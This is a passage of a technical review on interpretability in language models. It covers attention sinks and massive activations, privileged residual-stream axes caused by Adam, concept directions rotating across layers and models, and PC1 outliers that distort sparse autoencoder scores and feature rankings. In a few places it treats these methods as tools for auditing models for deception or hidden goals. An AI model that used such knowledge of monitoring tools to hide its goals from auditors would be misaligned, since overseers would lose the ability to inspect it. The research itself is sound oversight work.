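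The last row of the table also fits this view poorly. If sinks mainly protect long contexts, a model trained only to predict late positions should have the most sinks, but it has few. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mostly help heads to concentrate on nearby tokens. However, they measured every sink ratio on sequences of 64 tokens, and this model had never been trained to predict anything that early in a text. Measuring its sink ratio at positions beyond 1,024 would be a fairer test between the two explanations.

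Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues extend the idea into a theory of three phases, in which early layers mix information, middle layers compress it and late layers refine it. They prove that massive activations force compression. If M is the squared length of the first token's vector in a text, and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the other tokens' vectors, a single direction accounts for at least M / (M + R) of the total squared length. With a first vector of length 1,000 and a thousand others of length 1, this minimum is 99.9 percent.

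The proof is correct, but it holds even if the other thousand vectors are as varied as possible, so it shows only that one long vector dominates the measure. Recomputing the measure without the first token would show whether the model has compressed the information in the remaining tokens.

### Weakening the sinks of a trained model

Removing sinks is harder once a model has learned to rely on them. When Shi and colleagues added gates to Qwen3-4B during fine-tuning, it scored 49.5 percent on the MMLU exam, compared with 53.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Their own method zeroes the coordinates of the first token's attention input that have the largest normalization gains. Masking 10 percent of the coordinates in the fine-tuned model raised its average over five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9, but masking all of them lowered it to 37.9. They conclude that weakening sinks improves performance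 and removing them reduces it.

The gains are small, and on Llama 3.1 8B the same masking without retraining slightly lowered most scores. Masking every coordinate may not remove the sink either. If the projections have no biases, a zero input gives a zero key and a zero value, so a head can still attend to that position and add nothing to the stream. The head only loses the ability to adjust how well that key matches its query. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with every coordinate masked, it averaged 62.2, so it could largely adapt.

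Some sinks may need a different explanation. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes additional sinks, found in certain models, that behave differently from those at the BOS token. It does not settle what causes them.

### Spikes and the message channel

In Llama 2 7B, the residual stream carries a massive activation almost unchanged past 57 blocks, which supports the claim that the stream preserves what blocks write. But massive activations count against the further claim that the preserved content is information. At the first token, a massive activation is close to a constant, like a stored parameter, and while it lasts, later blocks can hardly read anything else at that position. This usually affects only a few tokens in a text, so most of the stream remains usable.

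Spikes are a bigger problem for linear methods because their effect comes through the divisor. If an analyst removes the spike from LLaMA2-7B but keeps the divisor frozen at 46, the other coordinates stay close to zero. In the real model, the divisor would shrink sharply and those coordinates would return to normal size. Attribution graphs, which hold attention patterns fixed, can't show why a head switched off. Spikes can also distort dictionaries, because dictionaries are trained to minimize squared error.

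Researchers could test whether spike tokens carry anything besides constants by replacing the whole vector at each one with its average, at every layer from the block that writes the spike to the block that removes it. The test would need models without a BOS token, and separate averages for first tokens and delimiters. If the loss didn't change, the model would not be using any other information at these positions. If the loss rose only for delimiters, later blocks would be using other information there despite the spike. Removing spikes from words like "polished", and separately adding them to neighbouring words, would test whether the model uses the spikes' location as information.

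Measuring the effect on the rest of the stream requires comparing models. The 7-billion-parameter models with and without gates make a good pair because they have the same perplexity. Researchers could steer both at ordinary tokens and measure how close the response is to proportional to the steering strength. If the gated model were no closer to proportional, analysts could handle spikes by excluding a few tokens. If it were much closer, the spikes and sinks would be interfering with linear methods throughout the text, and models with gates would be easier to audit.

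## Do directions keep their meaning across layers and models?

The fixed coordinates of massive activations are odd if the axes of the residual stream have no special meaning.

Analysts usually care less about single coordinates than about directions, such as one that separates honest text from deceptive text. They can reuse a direction at another layer only if it stays the same with depth, and in another model only if the two training runs produced the same coordinates. A model could have special axes without meeting either condition, so each condition needs its own evidence.

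### Changes of coordinates that leave a model unchanged

An analyst could multiply everything that enters the stream by an invertible matrix M and put M's inverse in front of every matrix that reads from it. Without normalization, each block would receive the same inputs as before, so the model's outputs wouldn't change. But M may stretch some directions and shrink others, which would change the angles between them. Cosine similarities would then depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

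Normalization rules out most of these changes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that if blocks read the stream through RMSNorm, a later matrix can undo M only when M is a rotation or reflection, possibly with a uniform change of scale. For example, let M double the first of two coordinates, and let normalization scale every vector to length 1. Together, these steps leave (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, so the matrix that undoes M would have to be the identity. But (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), which normalizes to (0.89, 0.45) instead of (0.71, 0.71), and the identity can't correct that. A rotation avoids this problem because it preserves lengths. It also preserves angles, so cosine similarities within one model are meaningful after all.

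Once the analyst has merged RMSNorm's learned gains γ into the next matrix, rotating the residual stream leaves the model's output unchanged, provided the weights are rotated to match. If the gains stay separate, with one for each coordinate, the only changes of basis that exactly preserve the output are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Oskin (2026) uses this restriction in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*.

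### Why some coordinates stand out

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for special axes in the residual stream of a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in magnitude somewhere in the test text.

To avoid relying on a threshold, they measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' distances from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. In many dimensions, the coordinates of a random direction, or of a sum of random directions, look like draws from a normal distribution. If feature directions were unrelated to the coordinate axes, the kurtosis of a stream vector would be about 3, the value for a normal distribution. If one coordinate were 20 times as large as the typical size of the other 1,279, the kurtosis would be about 74.

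The kurtosis was far above 3, and a fixed random rotation of the same vectors brought it down to almost exactly 3. A high value shows that the axes are special, but a value of 3 would be inconclusive.

LayerNorm was one possible cause of the outliers, since it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each its own gain. The researchers replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. The model performed just as well, and the outliers were, if anything, more pronounced. Another possible cause was rounding, because adding numbers of very different sizes loses precision, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in coordinates of their own. But when the researchers rotated the trained model's weights, the loss rose by far less than it varies between training runs.

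They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both matched the ordinary model's loss, so transformers don't need special axes to train well. The stream's kurtosis was about 3 in both. With the shared rotation, the outliers reappeared in the coordinates the blocks compute in, but with separate rotations, only faint traces remained. Outliers therefore seem to develop when many blocks work in the same coordinates and reinforce the same axes.

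That left Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, as the main candidate. Adam divides the update to each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. For a gradient of (3, 4), its first step changes both weights by the same amount, whereas plain gradient descent changes them in the ratio 3 to 4. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's step follows the gradient exactly. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of gradient descent. The 2023 study reached this explanation by elimination and did not rule out another cause.

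Later experiments add to the evidence that Adam causes the outliers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing Adam's running estimates, and this nearly eliminated the outliers. The result is strong evidence because the rotation specifically changes the axes in which Adam works. *S2D* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that kurtosis exceeds 100 under Adam but stays much lower under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and that making Adam less adaptive reduces outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that outliers also develop when Adam's running estimate covers a much shorter period than usual, so they don't depend on that setting.

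According to *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), gradient descent and the newer optimizers Muon and Shampoo respect rotation symmetry, while Adam and RMSProp do not. The paper analyses a product of two matrices rather than a transformer, so researchers would still have to check whether a transformer trained with Muon has no special axes. In an online discussion of the Adam hypothesis, Caples points out that SGD does not tend to remove existing special axes, and guesses that a model trained first with Adam and then with SGD would keep them.

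Neurons inside an MLP block differ from the stream's coordinates because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. A ReLU, for example, bends its output exactly where one neuron's input crosses zero, and a linear map can't remove the bend. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) use this in *Contravariance Theory* to prove that if two networks solve a hard task with no spare neurons, and their neighbouring layers match up to linear maps, their individual neurons must match too. The proof does not apply to the stream, because no such function acts on its coordinates. The stream's special axes appear to be a by-product of training, and analysts have no reason to expect a concept behind each one.

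### Concept directions at different depths

The best-known measurements of how concept directions change with depth are in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026). Henry studied 17 concepts, such as negation, certainty and deception, using about 250 pairs of contrasting sentences for each. At every layer of 29 models, Henry took a concept's direction to be the difference between the average residual streams of the two kinds of sentence. Henry divided the layers into segments, each around a peak in how well the concept separates the two kinds. The cosine between a concept's direction at the start of a segment and its direction at the end averaged 0.285 across the 493 pairs of concept and model, equivalent to an angle of about 73 degrees.

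Some of this apparent turning may be noise. Henry checked for this by estimating directions twice, from separate halves of the sentences. The two estimates had a cosine of about 0.97 in seven models, but only 0.76 in an eighth, Gemma-2-2B. This control was run at the peak, where the concept is clearest. At the start of a segment, the concept may hardly separate the sentences, which would make the estimated direction mostly noise and nearly perpendicular to everything. A low cosine could then mean that the concept had no clear direction yet. Henry acknowledges that the control is missing at the starting layer, but doubts that noise there would explain so large a gap.

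The average also depends on how the layers are divided into segments, since longer segments have lower cosines. The largest change between neighbouring layers barely depends on segment length and corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.62.

Henry's practical advice was to take a concept's direction just after it stops turning. Removing the direction there weakened the concept's separation at the final layer more than removing it at the peak in 69 percent of cases. Compared with other layers at a similar depth, however, the recommended layers won only 53 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. The advantage comes from intervening later, when the model has fewer layers left in which to rebuild the concept. (This control is a correction, and it reversed the conclusion of the paper's first version.)

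### One rotation for all concepts

If every concept turned in its own way, an analyst would have to find each one again at each layer. If they all turned together, one matrix per layer would be enough. Oskin tested this on five models similar to GPT-2 Small. Between neighbouring layers, he fitted the rotation R that minimizes

‖XR − Y‖

where the rows of X and Y are the streams of about 250,000 tokens at the two layers. This is called an orthogonal Procrustes fit. The concept directions played no part in it, yet R predicted their positions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that they stayed still. The turn was about 29 degrees per layer and nearly the same on different text.

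This is encouraging for linear methods, though it comes from small models that share one architecture and training set. Bhattacharya and Kolli split layer transitions into a rotation and a remainder in six instruction-tuned models. Oskin reports that they found the largest remainder at the final transition and warned that the size of their rotations might reflect only the stream's high dimension. In 768 dimensions, the Frobenius distance between two unrelated rotations is typically about √(2 × 768), or 39. Oskin's 29-degree turn gives about 14, so the same objection does not apply to it.

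A concept's direction can turn from layer to layer even though blocks only add to the stream. Suppose a concept contributes (1, 0), and the next block reads it and writes (0, 0.55). The sum, (1, 0.55), lies 29 degrees from the original direction, but its first coordinate is still 1. If nine layers each added a new perpendicular piece 0.55 times as long as the running sum, the cosine with the original direction would fall to 0.3, about Henry's average, with the original contribution still intact. A low cosine can therefore occur because later additions outweigh the original contribution, even if nothing has deleted it. Henry scales every direction to length 1, so his cosines can't distinguish this from deletion.

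*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* reports more mixed results. It measures how a layer responds to small changes in its input by comparing the 64 input directions that the layer amplifies most with the 64 output directions in which the amplified changes appear. The overlap is 1 if the two sets are the same and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rises from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. In the middle layers of OLMo 3 7B, it was 0.95 before training and 0.65 afterwards, so training creates much of the difference between input and output directions.

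The early layers amplify some directions about a million times more than others, so the paper is misleading when it calls them near-pure rotators. A rotation stretches nothing. The paper also finds that about 98 percent of the Jacobians' eigenvalues come in complex pairs, a sign of rotation, but a random matrix of the same size would have nearly 99 percent. Multiplying the Jacobians of all Llama's layers together shows that small changes at the start reach the end through the equivalent of about 7 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions, so a rotation could not predict what happens to an early edit.

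### Similar vectors, different concept directions

A token's whole residual stream vector changes much less from layer to layer than concept directions do. Lawson and colleagues found that a token's vectors at neighbouring layers are similar, and more so in larger models. A concept's direction can change while the whole vector stays similar because the concept is usually a small part of that vector.

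High similarity between whole vectors at two layers does not guarantee that a probe from the earlier layer still works at the later one. Suppose two sentences that differ only in sentiment give the streams (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) at one layer, and (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) at the next. The 10 stands for everything the two sentences have in common. Each sentence's vectors at the two layers have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but the direction that separates the sentences has turned by 90 degrees, and a probe from the earlier layer would now return zero for both. Lawson and colleagues subtract the average vector at each layer before comparing, but this removes only what is common to the whole dataset.

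### Dictionaries across training runs

Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights could learn the same features in rotated coordinates, since the loss doesn't favour any particular rotation. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine versions of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one version's residual stream, used it to rebuild the activations of the others, and measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average activation. From the third layer onwards, the average score was negative. Applying one rotation per layer and pair of models, fitted on a single batch of activations, raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99.

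That shows how badly a dictionary can fail without a change of coordinates. It is weaker evidence that the two models have the same features. In a tiny model trained to match brackets, McCann's dictionary also rebuilt random noise that had the same mean and covariance as real activations, scoring 0.94 to 0.98. The rotated activations of another run scored only slightly higher, at 0.976 to 0.990. A rotation that matches the broad shape of the activations might therefore be enough for a high score.

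A stricter test is whether a feature becomes active on the same tokens in both models. In the Pythia models, the average correlation between a feature's activations in two runs was below 0.08 at every layer without the rotation, and 0.25 to 0.44 with it. Between 15 and 51 percent of features, depending on the layer, reached a correlation above 0.5. Even after rotating, an auditor who moved a labelled feature from one run to another would often be measuring something other than what the label describes.

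One of McCann's other results fits poorly with his explanation. Separately trained dictionaries had nearly the same output directions without any rotation, with an average best cosine above 0.9 in most layers. If the runs differed by a random rotation, the best cosine among about 4,000 features in 512 dimensions would typically be below 0.2. Perhaps the dictionaries started from the same random directions and many features hardly moved during training. Repeating the comparison with different starting directions and only regularly active features would test this.

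The fitted rotations look random and show no bias toward the original axes. Adam's special axes evidently don't keep two training runs aligned, probably because a few outlier coordinates leave hundreds of others free to rotate.

McCann writes in his abstract that the rotation also transfers steering vectors, but in the Pythia experiments he added the vectors without rotating them. They disturbed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the source model's. This supports the warning against moving vectors unchanged, but it doesn't show that rotating them helps.

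Coordinates can also shift within a single training run. In McCann's test, a dictionary for one Pythia model at step 3,000 scored −0.86 at step 143,000, and 0.73 after rotation. The test covered only one layer and one pair of checkpoints, but the drop is a concern for anyone who wants to follow a feature through training.

Aligning two models at the output isn't enough to align their earlier layers either. Oskin rotated one model so that its unembedding matched another's as closely as possible, with an R² of 0.81. The models' concept directions in earlier layers were still about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be. The exact rotational freedom described earlier allows only one rotation, shared by all layers, so it can't explain this difference. The two runs must have arranged their middle layers differently, and an analyst would need a separate rotation for each layer. Oskin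 compared only two models.

### Steering across model families

Murphy and Brostow tested larger models, using the J-lens to give every word a direction at a middle layer. They compared 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. In late layers, models from different families arranged 1,456 words similarly relative to one another. The similarity was 0.78, where 1 means identical arrangements. It was 0.64 for the unembeddings alone, so much of the agreement comes from the output vocabulary.

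They then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words, used it to transfer the directions of 300 other words, and steered with the results. Steering towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Across 56 pairings of models, they compared these side effects with those of the receiving model's own direction for the word:

| What they transferred | Rank correlation, middle layers | Rank correlation, late layers |
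|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions, by rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| J-lens directions, by the best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Unembedding directions, by an unrestricted linear map | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The rotation therefore recovers 92 percent of what the best linear map achieves. With shuffled words, the correlation was zero or below. This is better evidence than McCann's reconstruction scores because it tests how the transferred directions affect outputs, using words left out of the fit. The 92 percent looks less impressive in light of the last row, where words' output directions, which ignore the middle layers altogether, come close in late layers. Early in the model, however, a word's output direction is a poor substitute for the direction that later layers respond to. At 20 to 33 percent of the depth, output directions score only 0.44 to 0.48, compared with about 0.85 for J-lens directions.

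Transfer can be weak even when a rotation achieves most of the best linear map's effect. Between language models and image classifiers trained without text, the rotation reached 84 to 85 percent of the best map's effect, but only 20 to 23 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own vector.

Normalization explains why angles are meaningful within one model, but not why they should be similar in two models. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models trained on the same world learn similar relations among concepts. Their tests cover single-token words, for which the matches between models are known in advance. An auditor looking for a hidden goal would have no known match for the goal itself, and would have to hope that a rotation fitted on ordinary words or text also mapped the goal's direction in one model to its direction in the other.

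### What a change of coordinates can repair

Special axes pose little problem for the view that each concept has a fixed direction, because any direction can be written equally well in rotated coordinates. A bigger problem is that concept directions rotate together from layer to layer, so a probe or steering vector can fail a few layers from where the analyst made it. One matrix per layer could correct most of this shared rotation if Oskin's result holds in large models, and the tuned lens and J-lens already fit such matrices. A rotation can't match a feature that has no counterpart in the other model, or correct for a layer that stretches some directions far more than others.

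Developers might avoid part of the problem by choosing the coordinates in advance. Oskin picked a random set of axes before training and added a loss term that encouraged activations in the first half of the model to be uncorrelated along them. Seven of eight runs trained successfully and adopted the chosen axes, with perplexity rising from 19.1 to 19.5. He expects models trained on the same axes to be directly comparable. But two models could have uncorrelated activations along the same axes and still represent a concept along different ones, so researchers would need to train two models this way and test whether a probe from one works in the other.

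Researchers could find out how much concept directions actually turn by repeating Henry's measurements with the split-half control at both ends of each segment. To distinguish overshadowing from deletion, they should also compute the projection ratio between the concept's original difference and its later ones, without scaling any of them to length 1.

The missing experiment is to rotate steering vectors for concepts such as deception, rather than for single words, and add them to models trained from other seeds. To pass, a rotated vector should produce the intended behaviour about as well as the receiving model's own vector, and better than a vector carried over by a rotation fitted to noise with the same covariance. If it failed, an auditor would have to find such directions again in every new model.

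## Do sparse dictionaries recover what the stream carries?

McCann's tests moved dictionaries between separately trained models, but dictionaries trained on the same model also disagree when only their random starting weights differ. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two such sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 percent of their features. If features were simply what the residual stream carries, every run should find the same ones. Delisle and Tan trace part of the disagreement to massive activations, which also distort the usual SAE scores.

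### Training and scoring a dictionary

An SAE turns an activation x into a long list of feature activations z, and then turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc))

x̂ = D z + b

The columns of D are the feature directions, and b is an offset. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Delisle and Tan used four times as many features as the stream has dimensions, set k to 64, and kept every feature direction at length 1. Other designs replace TopK with learned thresholds (JumpReLU) or with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the feature activations.

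The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. This is one minus the explained variance in McCann's tests, so lower is better. To rank features by importance, researchers set one feature at a time to zero in the reconstruction, feed the result back into the model and record how much the loss rises.

### What variance explained leaves out

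Early MLP blocks write massive activations at a few tokens, and these make the stream vary far more along one direction, the first principal component (PC1), than along any other. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounts for between 70 percent (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9 percent (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance.

Let w₁ be PC1's share of the variance. Squared errors in perpendicular directions add up, so the score splits into two parts:

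FVU(total) = w₁ FVU(PC1) + (1 − w₁) FVU(rest)

The SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, which makes the first term negligible. Dropping it gives

FVU(rest) / FVU(total) ≈ 1 / (1 − w₁)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, so the factor is about 890. The SAE's total FVU is 0.00037, so it explains 99.96 percent of the variance. Multiplying 0.00037 by 890 gives 0.33, so the SAE misses about 33 percent of the variance outside PC1. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2 percent in all nine models where Delisle and Tan checked it.

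Their set-up probably exaggerates the factor, because it cuts texts off at 128 tokens. In a released dictionary for Pythia-160M, PC1's share fell from 88 percent with texts of 128 tokens to 33 percent with texts of about 2,000, presumably because the first token is a smaller part of a long text. The error outside PC1 hardly changed, at 19 and 18 percent, but the total score understated it by much less with the longer texts.

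Cosine similarity has the same weakness, because one very large coordinate can outweigh all the others. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to five coordinates dominate the cosine similarities between tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99 percent of the average similarity between random tokens. Setting these coordinates to zero showed that they did not dominate the models' predictions in the same way. Standardizing each coordinate (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) brought the similarities closer to human judgments of word meaning.

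### The most important features recur least

Delisle and Tan count a feature as recurring if another run contains a feature whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The top 50 also recurred less often than the dictionary as a whole in six other models. In all seven models, the first principal component accounts for at least 93 percent of the variance.

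Across whole dictionaries, more important features are slightly more likely to recur, as one would expect, since the model and its data should determine these features most tightly. The pattern reverses only at the top of the ranking, but researchers who trace circuits usually choose their features from there.

This happens because an SAE can rebuild a single direction in many ways. Suppose PC1 is the first of three coordinates and the activation is (12, 0, 0). One feature along (1, 0, 0) with an activation of 12 rebuilds it exactly. So do two features along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) with activations of 10 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. Another run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). The cosine between any tile from one run and any tile from the other is only 0.36, so none of them counts as recurring. All these solutions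 have zero error, and TopK training does not favor any of them.

The example also shows why tiles seem important. Setting one of the first pair to zero leaves (6, −8, 0), which removes half of PC1 and puts −8 in a coordinate that should be zero. To find out which change raises the loss, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature that is perpendicular to PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this raised the loss 88 to 100 percent as much as removing the whole feature. A tile's high importance score therefore mostly measures a broken cancellation inside the SAE and is weak evidence about how the model works.

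The dictionaries fit this account closely. Delisle and Tan measured each feature's alignment with PC1 by the squared cosine. Features below 0.01 recurred at the ordinary rate, tiles with intermediate values recurred at most 2.6 percent of the time, and the few above 0.6 recurred in every run. Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1 percent of its active features. In the worst case, the tiles' share of total importance was 66 times their share of active features.

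Zeroing features causes part of the problem. In another test, the researchers left a feature's zeros alone and replaced its positive activations with other positive values it often takes. When they ranked features this way, 83 percent of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any change to the SAE. Only 27.5 percent did in Pythia-1.4B, so the choice of ablation doesn't explain the whole problem.

In the toy case, the aligned feature needs a total activation of 12 and the pair of tiles 20, so a penalty on the total should favour the aligned feature. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the recurrence of the top 50 rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 percent. SAEs trained with an ordinary L1 penalty reached 95 to 100 percent recurrence in every model.

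With the penalty, the number of partly aligned features in GPT-2 rose from 65 to about 1,300. They still made up 73 percent of the top 50, but most of them now recurred across runs. The penalty seems to work largely by making different runs settle on the same tiles, rather than by replacing the tiles with one aligned feature. It can also be fragile. In separate GPT-2 runs that clipped the gradients, the same penalty left only 53 active features, and the SAE did no better outside PC1 than guessing the average.

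### Taking PC1 out

A more direct remedy is the PC1 bypass. Before training, the analyst subtracts each activation's component along PC1, and the SAE learns to rebuild only what is left. The analyst then adds the component back before passing the reconstruction to the model. The table gives Delisle and Tan's results for five models:

| Model | PC1 share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Top 50 that recur | Top 50 with bypass | Whole dictionary that recurs |
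|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 46.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 58.1% |

The table's figures are for SAEs without the bypass, except in the two columns before the last, which compare both kinds of SAE. Gemma 2 never had the problem, which is consistent with its lower PC1 share. So is the result for the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11 percent of the variance and 96 percent of the top 50 recur without a bypass.

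The bypass also lowered the error outside PC1, by 34 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5 percent in the other models. In three of the models, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features to rebuild PC1 at tokens with massive activations. The bypass frees those features for other content. The bypass stores one extra number per token, but most of the gain remained when the researchers reduced k to 63 to compensate. Inserting the SAE's reconstruction into Qwen raised the loss by 0.065 nats with the bypass and 0.115 without it.

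Analysts can correct the ranking of an existing dictionary without retraining it by leaving out every feature whose alignment with PC1 is at least 0.01. This excludes 0.7 to 3.9 percent of active features. Of the 50 most important features that remain, 77.5 to 96 percent recur. Their effects are much smaller, averaging 0.013 nats in GPT-2 compared with 0.097 for the original top 50. Leaving out the first token of each text is simpler but works only for some models. It reduces PC1's share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7 percent.

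Better-chosen features gave analysts only modest control over the model. Delisle and Tan edited five features from the top 50 to try to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, this never worked with the original ranking, and it worked in 9, 32 and 4 percent of cases, respectively, with the corrected ranking. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked in about 65 percent of cases with either ranking.

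The same confound affects crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two sets of activations, such as two layers or two training checkpoints. In Pythia-1.4B, only 3 to 4 percent of a crosscoder's top 50 features recurred. Bypassing PC1 in both inputs raised this to between 83 and 93 percent. Without the bypass, a crosscoder's top features would be unreliable evidence of how a model changed during training.

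Many released dictionaries largely avoid the scoring problem. The error outside PC1 is typically only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total error in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, compared with 2.1 times in Gemma Scope 2. Preprocessing partly explains the low ratios. OpenAI normalizes each activation first, and for one of its dictionaries the ratio is 1.03 on normalized activations and 10.9 on the originals. The typical ratio for Qwen Scope is about 99. Its training excluded extreme activations, and leaving out about 0.8 percent of tokens lowers the ratio to about 1.03 in early and middle layers.

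Across the whole dictionary, only 44 to 68 percent of features recur, whether or not PC1 is removed. Removing it changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in classifiers that used 20 SAE features to judge sentiment, topic or emotion. It made automatic descriptions of the top features more accurate in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

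The bypass also sets PC1 aside without explaining it. Delisle and Tan tested whether PC1 carries information by replacing each token's PC1 value with the average for its position in the text. This barely changed the loss in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, so PC1 acts as a constant for each position in those models. In Qwen-2.5-7B the loss rose from 2.58 to 4.44, so PC1 carries information beyond position in that model, perhaps about which words have massive activations.

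### Dead features and dense features

Outliers can also leave an SAE with dead features, which are never active on any input. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied coordinates that have a large, nearly constant value at every token. Before training, when the biases are zero, a feature with encoder weights w receives the input

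w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A weight of 0.01 on that coordinate adds 10, so the feature is active on every input. A weight of −0.01 subtracts 10, so it is never active.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of such outliers by γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. They derive that the share of features whose input is negative on all of 100,000 samples is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is under 2 percent at γ = 2 and 39 percent at γ = 15, which is roughly the γ of the protein model AlphaFold3. TopK kills many more features, because those best aligned with μ take places among the k largest on every input. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features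 that ReLU kills and 0.89 with the share that TopK kills.

Training can revive these dead features, but slowly. Those with permanently negative inputs recover only as the offset b approaches the average activation μ, and at γ of 30 or more, b had covered 50 to 70 percent of the distance after 2 million steps. Starting b at μ avoids the delay. In AlphaFold3, this reduced dead features at the start of training from 98 percent to under 5 percent. The method failed only for the genomic model Evo1, where four directions hold 99 percent of the variance and most features never rank in the top k. Whitening, which equalizes the variance across directions, fixed this.

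Dead features can't explain much of the disagreement between dictionaries for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without any dead features on every language model they tested. Subtracting the average removes outliers that are a constant offset, but not the variance added by massive activations at a few tokens. Delisle and Tan subtracted the average before training and still found tiles.

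Dense features have the opposite problem. They are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens, which makes them hard to describe. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense features are a by-product of training. They deleted the directions spanned by the dense features of a Gemma 2 2B SAE from the activations, then trained a new SAE on the result. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead deleted the directions spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features again. Dense features therefore reflect something in the stream. But a massive activation could pass this test too, so the test doesn't establish that dense features carry information.

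Better evidence comes from what some dense features do. Several track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. One pair in a late layer correlates strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next token. Deleting one of the pair's directions changed that uncertainty, but much less when the normalization was frozen, so the pair probably works like the confidence neurons described earlier. Other pairs change meaning with the text. In one passage, a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair separated healthcare from press conferences. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explain less than half of the dense features they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

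Dense features usually come in pairs that point in opposite directions. SAE activations can't be negative, so a quantity that takes both signs needs two features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) proves that the best SAE for a single number uses one feature if the number is rarely active and two opposite features if it is dense. In Gemma 2 2B, one such pair points along PC1 and reconstructs most of it, so the SAE has little need for tiles. This may help explain why Gemma 2 doesn't have the problem.

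### The error that outliers do not explain

Even with the bypass, the SAEs in Delisle and Tan's experiments missed 11 to 28 percent of the variance outside PC1. They still did far better than choosing the 64 best principal components for each token. In Pythia-1.4B, that method missed 53 percent and the SAE missed 23 percent. Outliers account for about a third of the original error outside PC1 in Qwen-2.5-7B and at most 5 percent in the other models, so most of the error needs another explanation.

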